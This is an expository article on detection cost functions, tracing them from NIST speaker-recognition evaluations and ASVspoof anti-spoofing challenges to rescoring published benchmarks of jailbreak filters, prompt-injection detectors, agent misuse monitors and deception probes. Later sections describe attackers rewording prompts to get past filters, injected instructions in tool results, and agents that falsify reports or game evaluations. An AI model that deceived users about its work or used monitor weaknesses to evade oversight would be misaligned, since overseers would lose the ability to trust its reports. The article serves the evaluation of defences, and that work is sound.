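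In 2012 NIST stopped asking for decisions and required every score to be a log-likelihood ratio, so that it could apply the threshold ln β itself. Brümmer and colleagues recommend this division of work, in which the user, here NIST, supplies the prior. The change also made the test harder, because a team could no longer just tune one threshold on old data. The same scores had to work at two thresholds, 4.6 and 6.9, and a team could do well at both only if its scores were accurate over that range.

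NIST also suggested a change to Cllr in 2012. Most impostors are easy to reject, so their exact scores do not matter in practice, but those scores strongly influence Cllr. NIST's variant leaves out the region where the miss rate is below 10% to focus on thresholds with few false alarms.

Since 2016 NIST has also divided the trials into groups, such as men and women, and averaged the cost over the groups. In 2024 it used eight groups for voices. The same thresholds apply to every group, so scores that are too high in one language or on one type of recording raise a system's cost. Weighting the groups equally is another choice about whose errors matter, since real users may not fall into eight equal groups.

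### How many trials an extreme setting needs

George Doddington, a speech researcher who worked on the NIST evaluations, proposed a rule of thumb called the "rule of 30". At least 30 errors give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.05% this precisely therefore takes about 60,000 trials without the target speaker.

A higher β moves the best threshold upwards, where false alarms are rarer and harder to measure. For the imaginary detector with an EER of 5%, the requirements are:

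| β | False-alarm rate at the best threshold | Non-target trials for 30 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.96% | 3,100 |
| 99 | 0.12% | 25,000 |
| 199 | 0.057% | 53,000 |
| 999 | 0.009% | 330,000 |

NIST planned the 1999 test with this kind of calculation. It expected the false alarm rate to be a tenth of the miss rate, so it included ten times as many impostor trials as target trials to get equal numbers of both errors. With at most 4,000 recordings, that gave about 40,000 impostor trials, far more than a β of 9.9 requires but far fewer than the 2010 setting would have needed.

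Too few trials also make the score noisy, which is probably what NIST meant when it mentioned stability in 2012. With 60,000 impostor trials and a β of 999, each false alarm adds 0.017 to the cost. Ten more false alarms add 0.17, enough to change the ranking of systems with similar scores.

Even a very large number of trials may not be enough, because the rule assumes that errors are independent. The 2024 development set contained 1.17 million audio trials but only 20 speakers. If two of them sound alike, a system can make the same mistake thousands of times, and these errors provide much less information than the same number of independent errors would. A safety benchmark with thousands of rewordings of a few requests has the same weakness.

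Filter B from the previous section stops 0.05% of benign requests, so an evaluator would need 60,000 independent benign requests to expect 30 false alarms and check that figure. Anthropic's sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations would give 30 false alarms only if the rate were at least 0.6%. Checking the miss rate takes far fewer requests, because at filter B's rate of 20%, 150 harmful requests should produce 30 misses.

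### Results from 2024

Eleven teams from 26 sites took part in the 2024 evaluation. Greenberg and colleagues found significant gains from combining voice and face data and from unrestricted training data. Singer and colleagues later examined how the audio results varied with factors such as language and how much speech was available from the target speaker.

Two teams have published detailed costs. Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, in *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, describe a joint entry from Johns Hopkins University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cumani, Silnova and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24*, cover an entry by researchers in Turin, Brno and Madrid. Their main voice systems had these costs:

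| Team and training data | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| JHU-MIT, NIST's fixed list | 0.547 | 0.574 |
| ABC, NIST's fixed list | 0.514 | 0.530 |
| JHU-MIT, unrestricted | 0.318 | 0.366 |
| ABC, unrestricted | 0.380 | 0.387 |

With the fixed training data, both systems had a little over half the cost of never flagging anyone. Adding faces reduced the cost far more than better voice models did. On the combined trials, JHU-MIT's unrestricted system had an actual cost of 0.415 with voices alone and 0.087 with voices and faces.

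The ABC systems were almost perfectly calibrated, and JHU-MIT's were reasonably close. Calibration had been a gamble for JHU-MIT, though. The team had only the 20 development speakers to show how its scores would behave under the new conditions. It could learn the calibration from speakers to whom the system had already adapted, or adapt the system to ten speakers and use its scores on the other ten. It didn't know which would suit the test, so it submitted a blend. Once the results were in, Villalba and colleagues compared the options for their best single system:

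| Scores used for calibration | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers the system had adapted to | 0.379 | 1.04 |
| Held-out speakers | 0.374 | 0.395 |
| Blend | 0.377 | 0.457 |

The system separated speakers about equally well in all three cases. But with the first calibration, it would have done worse than a system that never flagged anyone. Its scores on familiar speakers had been too good, so a calibration based on them didn't suit new speakers. A company could make the same mistake by setting a jailbreak filter's threshold using attacks from the filter's training data.

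For some of these systems, EER led to different conclusions than cost did. A recalibrated version of JHU-MIT's fixed-data system had an EER of 5.6% for both men and women, but its actual cost was 0.588 for men and 0.495 for women, partly because it was less well calibrated on men's voices. Cumani and colleagues found that cosine scoring, a simple measure of how similar two voice representations are, did fairly well on NIST's cost but had the worst or nearly the worst EER of the methods they compared.

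### What a shared setting achieves

Results within one evaluation are directly comparable because all teams are scored with the same setting. ABC had the lower actual cost with fixed training data and JHU-MIT had the lower one with unrestricted data, and neither team could have reversed that by choosing a more favorable metric. Comparing results between years is much harder because NIST changes the test data as well as β. In 2010 it reported minimum costs for the core test under both the old and new settings. In 2012 it asked teams to run their unmodified 2010 systems on the new data and to keep their current systems for later comparisons. Rerunning an old system is better than reporting costs under both settings because it also corrects for changes in difficulty.

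Shared settings also influence what researchers build. Villalba and colleagues trained their combination of models at a prior of 0.01 and chose its components by the average actual cost at NIST's two priors. Cumani and colleagues also trained theirs at 0.01. For one of their classifiers, a calibration method tuned to that prior gave a slightly better official cost than a more general method (0.398 against 0.401) but a worse Cllr (0.230 against 0.203). A user with a very different β might therefore prefer the method with the worse official cost.

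The campaigns are good evidence that stating costs in advance is practical and makes teams take thresholds seriously. They can't show how much of the field's progress is due to the metric, because no comparable group of researchers spent the same decades competing on EER. They provide even less evidence that the costs are right, since NIST's scoring rules don't tie them to any measured loss, and β for telephone speech fell from 99 and 199 to 19 within two years without explanation.

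Using these settings for a safety classifier implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a needless refusal. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the setting from before 2010 makes a miss about 100 times as bad. The first of the two 2024 settings makes it about 10 times as bad, and the 2010 setting makes the two errors equally bad.

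## Anti-spoofing evaluations, where an attacker is part of the test

The impostors in NIST's evaluations are other speakers who aren't trying to fool the system. A fraudster using voice-cloning software is trying to get past a detector, as is someone who rewrites a forbidden request until a jailbreak filter lets it through. Speech researchers have run public tests against deliberate attacks since 2015, in the ASVspoof challenges, and had to extend the detection cost function to score these tests.

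### Why ASVspoof dropped the equal error rate

The 2015 and 2017 challenges tested spoofing detectors, which the field calls countermeasures, on their own and ranked them by EER. This kept the task simple enough for researchers who knew nothing about speaker verification, and almost 50 participants submitted results in 2017.

A bank would use a countermeasure together with a speaker verifier, and Kinnunen and colleagues argued in 2018 that the countermeasure's equal error rate (EER) was a poor guide to how the pair would perform. Most of the bank's callers are genuine customers and few are attackers, so the bank rarely wants to miss attacks and reject genuine callers at the same rate. The harm from a missed attack also depends on the verifier. If a cloned voice sounds human but not much like the victim, the verifier will reject it even when the countermeasure misses it. Missed attacks are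 expensive when the clones fool the verifier nearly every time. Two countermeasures with equal EERs can therefore leave the bank with very different losses.

### Three kinds of caller and two detectors

The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) measures the expected cost of errors when a spoofing detector and a speaker verifier work together. Kinnunen and colleagues proposed it in 2018. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) simplified it by replacing the separate costs for each detector's mistakes with one cost for each bad outcome, since a customer who can't get into an account is affected the same way whichever detector was responsible.

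Each caller is a genuine customer, an ordinary impostor or an attacker using fake speech. The countermeasure screens each call first and passes on those it classifies as human speech. The verifier then checks whether the voice is the customer's, and a caller gets access only if both systems accept the call.

Suppose the countermeasure wrongly rejects a share m of human speech and wrongly accepts a share f of fakes. The verifier wrongly rejects a share M of customers, and wrongly accepts a share F of ordinary impostors and a share S of fakes. If the two detectors err independently, both accept a fake with probability f × S, and the probabilities of the other combinations are also found by multiplying.

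The table shows an example with m = 2%, f = 5%, M = F = 1% and S = 80%. The priors and costs are those of the hypothetical bank in both papers. Attacks make up 5% of calls, and 99% of the remaining callers are customers. Rejecting a customer costs 1, and letting in an impostor or an attacker costs 10.

| What goes wrong | Probability for that kind of caller | Out of 10,000 calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
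| The countermeasure rejects a customer | m | 188 | 188 |
| The countermeasure passes a customer and the verifier rejects them | (1 − m) × M | 92 | 92 |
| An ordinary impostor gets past both | (1 − m) × F | 1 | 9 |
| An attack gets past both | f × S | 20 | 200 |

The total is about 490, or 0.049 per call. In general, weighting each probability by its prior and cost gives

t-DCF = C_miss × π_customer × [m + (1 − m) × M] + C_fa × π_impostor × (1 − m) × F + C_attack × π_attack × f × S

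In the 2019 challenge the organisers ran one verifier for everybody, so M, F and S were constants and entrants could change only m and f. Collecting the terms gives a much simpler formula:

t-DCF = C0 + C1 × m + C2 × f

C0 is the verifier's own cost on customers and ordinary impostors, which would remain even with a perfect countermeasure. C1 is the cost of rejecting every customer, C_miss × π_customer, minus C0. C2 is C_attack × π_attack × S, so attacks that the verifier would stop anyway carry little weight. In the example C0 is 0.010, C1 is 0.930 and C2 is 0.400.

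Without a countermeasure, the bank's cost would be C0 + C2, or 0.410, so this countermeasure removes nearly nine-tenths of the cost. But if only one call in 1,000 were an attack, the cost would be 0.031 with the countermeasure and 0.019 without it. The bank would then do better to switch off the countermeasure, which would reject too many customers for the few attacks it stopped.

The independence assumption is mainly a convenience that lets one team measure the countermeasure and another the verifier, even on different data. Kinnunen and colleagues defend it in the 2020 paper by arguing that the two detectors do different jobs and usually rely on different features and training speakers. They accept that some dependence may remain when both process the same recordings. Dependence hardly matters in the example, because the formula gives 4% and at most 5% of attacks could get past both detectors.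 If the verifier accepted only 20% of attacks, the formula would give 1%, but the true figure could still be as high as 5%.

### How much the assumed number of attacks matters

In 2018 Kinnunen and colleagues rescored the ten best entries from each of the first two challenges, assuming in turn that 0.1%, 1% and 5% of calls were attacks. These are some of the 2017 results, with each entry's rank among the ten in brackets:

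| 2017 entry | EER | t-DCF, 0.1% attacks | t-DCF, 1% attacks | t-DCF, 5% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S01 | 6.9% (1) | 0.0277 (1) | 0.0646 (1) | 0.1126 (1) |
| S02 | 12.4% (2) | 0.0305 (9) | 0.0984 (9) | 0.1847 (2) |
| S06 | 18.0% (6) | 0.0291 (2) | 0.0856 (2) | 0.2429 (9) |
| S10 | 21.2% (10) | 0.0300 (4) | 0.0914 (4) | 0.2554 (10) |
| No countermeasure | – | 0.0307 | 0.1016 | 0.4169 |

In the paper's figures, the t-DCF ranking gets closer to the EER ranking as the prior rises, although the abstract describes the two rankings as differing at the higher priors. The differences in cost do grow with the prior, and the gap between the best and worst of the ten entries goes from 0.003 to 0.143. For 2017, the rank correlation between EER and t-DCF, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, is close to zero at the two lower priors and about 0.8 at a prior of 5%. For the 2015 entries,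 it rises with the prior from about 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9.

The weights explain this. At a prior of 5%, wrongly rejecting human speech counts about 1.9 times as much as wrongly accepting fakes, which is close to the even balance that the EER measures. It counts about 10 times as much at 1% and about 99 times as much at 0.1%, so the best threshold rejects hardly any human speech. A countermeasure can do well at the EER point but badly at that threshold, as S02 did.

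The reanalysis therefore supports replacing the EER, but mainly for applications where attacks are rare. With one attack in 1,000 calls, the choice of entry also made little practical difference. S01 cut the cost by only a tenth compared with having no countermeasure, and most of the others cut it by less than 5%.

### One formula for any design

The t-DCF requires scores from two separate detectors, and a caller gets in only if both accept. Many newer systems instead use a single network to check identity and authenticity together, or combine the two scores before deciding. For a 2022 challenge that allowed such designs, the organisers went back to EERs. One of these EERs pooled ordinary impostors with attacks, so the result depended on how many of each the test contained.

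Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, removed the restriction by ignoring what happens inside the system. The architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF) requires only a single score that rises with the evidence for a genuine customer. At a given threshold, the system rejects some share of customers (P_miss) and accepts some share of ordinary impostors (P_impostor) and of attacks (P_attack). The cost is

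a-DCF = C_miss × π_customer × P_miss + C_fa × π_impostor × P_impostor + C_attack × π_attack × P_attack

Evaluators measure the three rates directly on the complete system, so they don't need to assume independence. As with the ordinary DCF, they divide the result by the lower of the two blind policies' costs. With no attacks, the formula reduces to NIST's.

Shim and colleagues tried it on eight systems and could compute the t-DCF for only one of them. Two of the others show how the attack prior can decide the winner:

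| System | EER, customers against impostors | EER, customers against attacks | a-DCF, 5% attacks | a-DCF, 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.022 | 0.058 |
| S2 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.027 | 0.042 |

System S1 is better at catching fakes, while system S2 is better at telling speakers apart. S1 scores better overall if 5% of trials are attacks, but S2 does if only 1% are.

A third class also complicates the division of work between supplier and user that Brümmer and colleagues recommend. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, set out the best decision rule for three classes, which is to accept a caller if

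C_miss × π_customer > C_fa × π_impostor / LR_impostor + C_attack × π_attack / LR_attack

Here LR_impostor is the probability of the recording if it comes from the customer, divided by its probability if it comes from an ordinary impostor. LR_attack is the same ratio with an attack in place of the impostor. Because the right side has two terms, the user can't move all the priors and costs into a threshold, as they could with one term.

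Suppose one recording has an LR_impostor of 1,000 and an LR_attack of 5, and another has 50 for both. With the bank's costs, the second is safer to accept if 5% of calls are attacks, but the first is safer if only one call in 10,000 is an attack. No single score can rank the two recordings correctly for users with such different attack rates, so a supplier would have to provide both likelihood ratios and let each user combine them.

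### ASVspoof 5 and the winner that accepted every fake

ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, used a normalised DCF for stand-alone countermeasures and the a-DCF for complete systems. For countermeasures, Wang and colleagues set the attack prior at 5%, the cost of rejecting a genuine recording at 1 and the cost of accepting a fake at 10. Genuine recordings are 19 times as common as fakes, and rejecting one costs a tenth as much as accepting a fake, so β, the relative weight on false rejections, is 1.9. Accepting everything gives a normalised cost of 1, and rejecting everything gives 1.9.

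The organisers ranked entries by minDCF, the detection cost at the best threshold found afterwards, and also reported actDCF, the detection cost at the preset threshold. Teams could train only on the challenge's own data in the closed condition, but could add outside data and pretrained models in the open condition.

| Entry | Condition | Rank | EER | minDCF | actDCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | Open | 1 | 2.6% | 0.075 | 1.000 |
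| T36 | Open | 2 | 3.4% | 0.094 | 1.000 |
| T27 | Open | 3 | 3.4% | 0.094 | 0.138 |
| T32 | Closed | 1 | 8.6% | 0.244 | 0.996 |
| T24 | Closed | 3 | 10.4% | 0.2975 | 0.2976 |

T45 separated genuine speech from fakes better than any other entry, but at the preset threshold it accepted every recording, including every fake. The threshold was −ln 1.9, or about −0.64, which is right if the scores are log-likelihood ratios. According to Wang and colleagues, the top systems had instead rescaled their scores to lie between 0 and 1, so every score was above the threshold.

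The scores still separated fakes from genuine recordings. If fakes score around 0.1 and genuine recordings around 0.9, multiplying every score by 10 and subtracting 5 moves the two groups to around −4 and 4, on either side of the threshold. The order of the recordings doesn't change, so the EER and minDCF stay the same.

T36 and T27 were practically tied on both of those measures, but with their preset thresholds, T27 would have protected a user well and T36 not at all. In the open condition, 14 of the 34 entries had an actDCF of exactly 1. If the entries had been ranked by actDCF, T27 would have won and T45 would have shared 20th place.

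The challenge's rules explain the poor calibration better than careless engineering does. ASVspoof 5 encouraged log-likelihood ratios but didn't require them, and its main score ignored calibration, so fixing it couldn't improve a team's ranking. Teams could even improve their score while making calibration worse, as Rohdin and colleagues did by averaging three models. On the development data, one of the three had a minDCF of 0.085 and an actDCF of 0.110. Averaging lowered the minDCF to 0.069 but raised the actDCF to 1. In NIST's 2024 evaluation, which required log-likelihood ratios, the main voice systems with published costs were much better calibrated.

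Some later papers pay more attention to the preset threshold. *QBFF* (2026) reports actDCF at the ASVspoof 5 threshold without tuning it for each system. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper about its own detector, notes that the service returns a capped probability, so its actDCF describes the product as deployed, not the best it could do. *SpAArSIST* (2026) includes the gap between actDCF and minDCF in a composite ranking. The composite rescales each measure between the best and worst systems compared, so adding one very bad system could change how the others rank, a problem that scoring with stated costs avoids.

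### What recalibration can repair

Poor calibration would be a minor problem if rescaling the scores always fixed it, but a correction fitted on known attacks may not work on new ones. Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WeDefense*, a software toolkit for detecting fake audio, with two detectors on the ASVspoof 5 data. The detectors were ResNet18, a conventional network, and SSL-MHFA, which is built on a large pretrained speech model. They fitted a correction that scales and shifts the scores on the development set, then applied it unchanged to the evaluation set, which contains different attacks.

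| Detector and data | EER | actDCF before | actDCF after | Cllr before | Cllr after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, development | 18.6% | 0.741 | 0.283 | 4.14 | 0.54 |
| ResNet18, new attacks | 32.6% | 0.887 | 0.723 | 5.92 | 0.91 |
| SSL-MHFA, development | 1.2% | 0.121 | 0.047 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| SSL-MHFA, new attacks | 8.1% | 0.417 | 0.224 | 1.28 | 0.56 |

The "before" scores were already log-likelihood ratios, which Zhang and colleagues had computed from the networks' probabilities, allowing for the mix of classes in the training data. In principle this should give calibrated scores, but overfitting or a mismatch between training and test data can prevent that. The corrected results on the development data are somewhat optimistic, because the correction was fitted to the same data.

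On new attacks, the correction cut the actual cost by 46% for SSL-MHFA but by only 18% for ResNet18. It probably worked in both cases. Two challenge entries with EERs of 7.4% and 7.7% on the same evaluation data had minDCFs of 0.215 and 0.224, so SSL-MHFA's corrected cost of 0.224 must be close to the lowest that any threshold could give. By the same comparison, the lowest cost for ResNet18 is somewhere between 0.70 and 0.80. Most of the remaining cost came from failing to tell the new fakes from real speech, which no rescaling can fix.

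Cllr is less favourable to SSL-MHFA because it covers all thresholds. SSL-MHFA separated the classes better than T24, but its Cllr after correction was worse, at 0.56 compared with 0.42. Its corrected scores were about right near the ASVspoof 5 threshold, but a user with very different error costs couldn't rely on them.

An earlier experiment went much worse. In the 2020 paper, Kinnunen and colleagues set countermeasure thresholds on the development data of the 2019 challenge and applied them to its evaluation data. For synthetic and converted speech, the two best systems had costs of 0.326 and 0.499, compared with 0.037 and 0.079 at the best thresholds in hindsight. For replayed recordings, the cost was hardly higher than at the best thresholds. Kinnunen and colleagues suggest this is because the organisers produced all the replay attacks with one simulation procedure, while many different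 teams built the synthetic ones. A threshold seems to hold up when new attacks resemble the old ones, but there is no guarantee that an attacker's next method will resemble them.

### From cloned voices to jailbreaks

A jailbreak is roughly analogous to a cloned voice, and a plainly worded harmful request to an ordinary impostor. If a filter misses 2% of the plain requests and 40% of the jailbreaks, its pooled miss rate is 21% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but 5.8% in traffic where one harmful request in ten is a jailbreak. The pooled rate depends on the mix of requests, which is the same defect as in the pooled EER of 2022. The a-DCF's remedy applies directly to filters, with the two miss rates measured separately and each given its own prior and cost.

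The costs may well differ, because someone who works for days on a jailbreak is probably more determined to use the answer than someone who types a dangerous question out of curiosity.

The AI model behind the filter has much the same role as the speaker verifier. A jailbreak that passes the filter does harm only if the model then gives a useful answer, so testing the filter alone can overstate or understate its value, as testing countermeasures alone did. Multiplying the two failure rates is riskier here because an attacker can keep rewording a prompt until it gets past both the filter and the model's own training. If each fails on 10% of jailbreaks, 1% succeed if the failures are independent, but 10% succeed if both fail on the same ones. The same problem applies to the two stages of a jailbreak filter. Running attacks against the complete system, as the a-DCF requires, avoids having to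 assume independence.

For ASVspoof 5, the organisers first trained surrogate detectors to stand in for the systems that would later enter the challenge. Volunteers then cloned voices, checked them against the surrogates and tuned their methods until the surrogates were more easily fooled. Some attacks also included filters designed to fool a countermeasure or a verifier. Earlier challenges had checked only that attacks fooled a speaker verifier. A jailbreak benchmark could similarly tune its prompts against several open safety classifiers before testing any others.

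The choice of surrogates affects the results. One of the ASVspoof surrogates was an LCNN, a type of neural network. Zhang and colleagues tested a related network, and its EER rose from 21.8% on the development set to 50.4% on the evaluation set, which is no better than guessing. They attribute the rise to attacks aimed specifically at LCNNs. Both of the organisers' baseline systems used the same designs as surrogates, and both had EERs above 29%. A classifier that resembles a surrogate may therefore look worse than an equally good one that doesn't, so a benchmark should use several surrogates and name them.

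Even tuned attacks are probably easier to detect than real ones in one respect, because the volunteers never had access to the entrants' detectors. A jailbreaker can send prompts to the deployed filter and see which ones work.

### A prior that nobody has measured

The 5% attack prior in ASVspoof 5 doesn't come from data. Kinnunen and colleagues used it in 2018 as the highest of three trial values for a hypothetical bank, which they described as an illustration not based on empirical figures. In the same paper, they chose the tenfold cost of accepting an impostor and called it similar to NIST's practice, although NIST's cost of 10 had been for missing the target. ASVspoof 5 used the same prior and costs in both of its tracks in 2024. The scenario for one track was telephone fraud, and the scenario for the other was fakes posted on social media to defame someone. Attacks are unlikely to be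 equally common and equally harmful in both.

The choice has a large effect. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the two filters earlier, a detector with T45's EER and perfect calibration would have these results at a cost ratio of 10:

| Share of attacks | β | Normalised cost | Fakes accepted | Genuine recordings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 0.07 | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.14 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
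| 0.1% | 99.9 | 0.31 | 22% | 0.1% |

The first row is close to T45's measured minimum of 0.075. If only one recording in 1,000 were fake, the same detector's normalised cost would be more than four times as high, and at its best threshold it would accept over a fifth of the fakes.

An asserted prior is reasonable for a contest, where everyone needs the same number and can see what it is, but it is a weaker basis for deciding how many users a deployed filter should refuse. Evaluators can at least report costs at several priors, as both t-DCF papers do.

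A fixed prior also leaves out the attacker's response. People send more attacks when attacks work, so the share of attacks depends partly on the detector. A filter that makes jailbreaking slow and tedious may reduce the number of attempts, but neither the t-DCF nor the a-DCF measures that reduction.

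## Benchmark studies of safety classifiers, and their results rescored by cost

No published evaluation of a safety classifier seems to use a detection cost function under that name, and searches for the term return only speech research. But many studies from 2025 and 2026 report both error rates, which are enough to calculate the normalised cost at a chosen β. Rescoring sometimes changes which detector ranks first, and in a few cases an impressive detector has a higher normalised cost than having no detector.

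### What researchers report

F1 is still a common headline score. *RealGuard* (2026), for example, compares its safety classifiers with others on weighted F1, which is the average of each class's F1, weighted by the class's share of the test set. Its three versions score 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than an earlier family of classifiers. *TWGuard* reports the false-alarm rate as well as F1, because its developers had seen false alarms annoy users and raise maintenance costs in deployment.

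In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors, which are safety classifiers that watch AI agents at work, on about 6,200 transcripts. In some transcripts, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. Others contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in an email or other tool result for the agent to obey. Pramod and colleagues reject F1 because it depends on the share of harmful cases. They instead report AUROC and each monitor's recall when it flags at most 10% of benign transcripts.

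Their objection to F1 is sound, but a 10% false-alarm rate is a generous limit. Within that limit, one of their best monitors caught 94% of the split-up attacks. If one transcript in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor with those rates would raise about 106 false alarms for each attack it caught, so it would be worth running only if a miss were more than about 106 times as bad as a false alarm.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, report miss and false-alarm rates without combining them. They paired 1,505 examples of misbehaviour by AI models with benign answers to the same tasks and had 22 models judge them. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation was −0.54). Training mostly replaced some errors with others. After training on examples of insecure code, a small model's miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but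 it then missed 86% of the coding answers that gamed an evaluation. The same model trained on examples of flattery and bias missed little misbehaviour of any kind, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of benign answers. At those false-alarm rates, even a monitor with no misses would score worse than having no monitor once β passed 1.6.

Some studies don't report enough to calculate a cost. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, compared six published defences for this protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Only three report a usable false-alarm rate. Two report none, and the sixth paper's figures are for its attack-testing software. The three usable rates depend heavily on the set-up. One defence flags between 2.35% and 29.41% of benign servers, depending on which language model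 runs it, and another has a false-alarm rate of 0.9% at a strict threshold and 38.9% at a loose one.

### Rescoring a product comparison

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including dedicated safety classifiers and general models prompted to look for harm. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are missing because other companies can't buy them separately. The paper reports detection rates, false-alarm rates, delays and prices separately rather than combining them into one score, because the right trade-off depends on the deployment. This is a good argument against a benchmark designer fixing the weights for everyone, but a much weaker one against a cost function that lets readers set their own.

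For prompt injection, two dedicated detectors did far better than the rest. By detection rate, Lakera Guard comes first.

| | Attacks caught | Benign inputs flagged | Cost at β = 0.1 | Cost at β = 1 | Cost at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.58 | 0.19 | 1.48 |
| PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

PIGuard has a lower detection cost than Lakera Guard once β exceeds about 0.25. If one input in 1,000 contained an attack, Lakera Guard would be the better choice only for someone who considered a miss more than 4,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

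Rescoring by cost doesn't change which classifier ranks first on undisguised harmful requests. Qwen3Guard caught the most (94.9%) and flagged none of the 300 benign requests, so its detection cost is lower than the runners-up's at every β. But a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 300 benign requests, and at a β of 100 that rate alone would bring the detection cost to 1. The test also has no borderline requests. An operator that expects very few harmful requests therefore can't tell from this test whether Qwen3Guard is worth running.

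In the jailbreak results, the benign cases are harmless requests inside a jailbreak wrapper, such as a role-play scenario or a strange encoding. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks and flagged 81.9% of these benign cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. Never flagging has a lower detection cost than Lakera Guard when β is above about 1.2, and a lower one than GPT-5.2 when β is above about 5.7. The right prior for setting β here is the share of harmful requests among those that look like jailbreaks. It is probably far higher than the share in all traffic, since hardly any ordinary request looks like a jailbreak.

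### A weighted error from Google DeepMind

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses the closest thing in this literature to a detection cost function. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text, so it takes very little compute to run. The probes in this paper look for requests for help with cyberattacks. To set thresholds and compare methods, the paper gives misses a weight of 5, false alarms on benign cybersecurity questions 2, and false alarms on ordinary traffic 50.

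Their published totals fit a calculation in which each weight multiplies the average error rate of its type and the sum is divided by 57, the total of the weights. A classifier that never flagged anything would then score 5/57, or 8.8%. They don't give this figure, but dividing by it turns their scores into normalised costs:

| Classifier | Average miss rate | False alarms on very long ordinary prompts | Weighted error | Normalised cost |
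|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 11.5% | 0.7% | 2.04% | 0.23 |
| The probe they selected | 16.5% | 1.2% | 2.64% | 0.30 |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 7.1% | 13.6% | 8.63% | 0.98 |
| MultiMax probe, first variant | 3.2% | 44.0% | 21.93% | 2.50 |
| MultiMax probe, second variant | 15.3% | 82.1% | 38.14% | 4.35 |

By these weights the last two probes are worse than no filter, and the linear probe barely breaks even. Few readers would guess that from an error of 8.63%. The scores are actual costs, as speech researchers use the term, because the thresholds came from separate validation data. That data contained only short prompts, and the worst probes failed when prompts grew to nearly a million tokens.

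Splitting benign traffic into two classes is sensible, much as the a-DCF separates ordinary impostors from attackers. The weakness is that each weight combines a prior with a cost. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses, so β is 10. That implies a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm if one request in 1,000 is an attack, and 10,000 times as bad if one in 100,000 is. A critic who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad can't tell whether these weights are too strict or too lenient without knowing the prior.

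### A probe with an AUROC of 0.979

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents' reports to users match what the agents did. The agents were given everyday office and shopping tasks with obstacles, such as a corrupted file or an order from a supposed superior. One probe tests for falsification, meaning an explicit false claim about a fact, an action or a result. It uses the activations of an open model as it replays the agent's run. On 37 runs with falsification and 295 without, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979.

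| False-alarm rate | Falsifying runs caught | Cost at β = 5 | Cost at β = 10 | Cost at β = 20 | Cost at β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 2% | 56.8% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Of the three settings, the 5% setting has the lowest detection cost up to a β of about 14, and the 2% setting has the lowest from there to about 28. Above 28, never flagging has a lower cost than any of them. If one run in 1,000 contained a false report, a β of 28 would correspond to a cost ratio of 35, so an operator with a lower ratio should leave the probe off rather than use any of these settings.

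The seemingly cautious 1% setting never gives the lowest detection cost, because it falls below the upper edge of the convex hull.

AUROC doesn't show any of this because it covers every threshold. The break-even β for the 2% setting is also uncertain. The probe caught 21 of the 37 runs at that setting, and with so few cases, the true share caught could plausibly be between 41% and 71%. That puts the break-even β between about 20 and 36.

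### What counts as one decision

The costs in that table rest on a shaky assumption. Zhang and colleagues count detections per run but false alarms per turn, and a run averages 16 turns. An honest run therefore has 16 chances to set off the alarm. If false alarms strike turns independently, the rates per run are much worse:

| False alarms per turn | Honest runs with at least one false alarm | β at which never flagging becomes cheaper |
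|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 1.3 |
| 2% | 28% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 56% | 1.8 |

The limit on β falls from 28 to about 2. With one false report in 1,000 runs, the cost ratio needed to justify the probe rises from 35 to nearly 500. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so the true values should lie between these extremes. Counting the honest runs with at least one flag would determine them.

The prior and the costs also depend on the unit, so an evaluator can't correct the mismatch by changing one number. If each run has 16 turns and one run in 1,000 contains a single false statement, one turn in 16,000 contains one. A false alarm on a turn might take a reviewer a minute to clear, while one that halts a run might waste an hour of work. The evaluator has to decide what the system will block or send for review, then measure both error rates, the prior and the costs for that unit.

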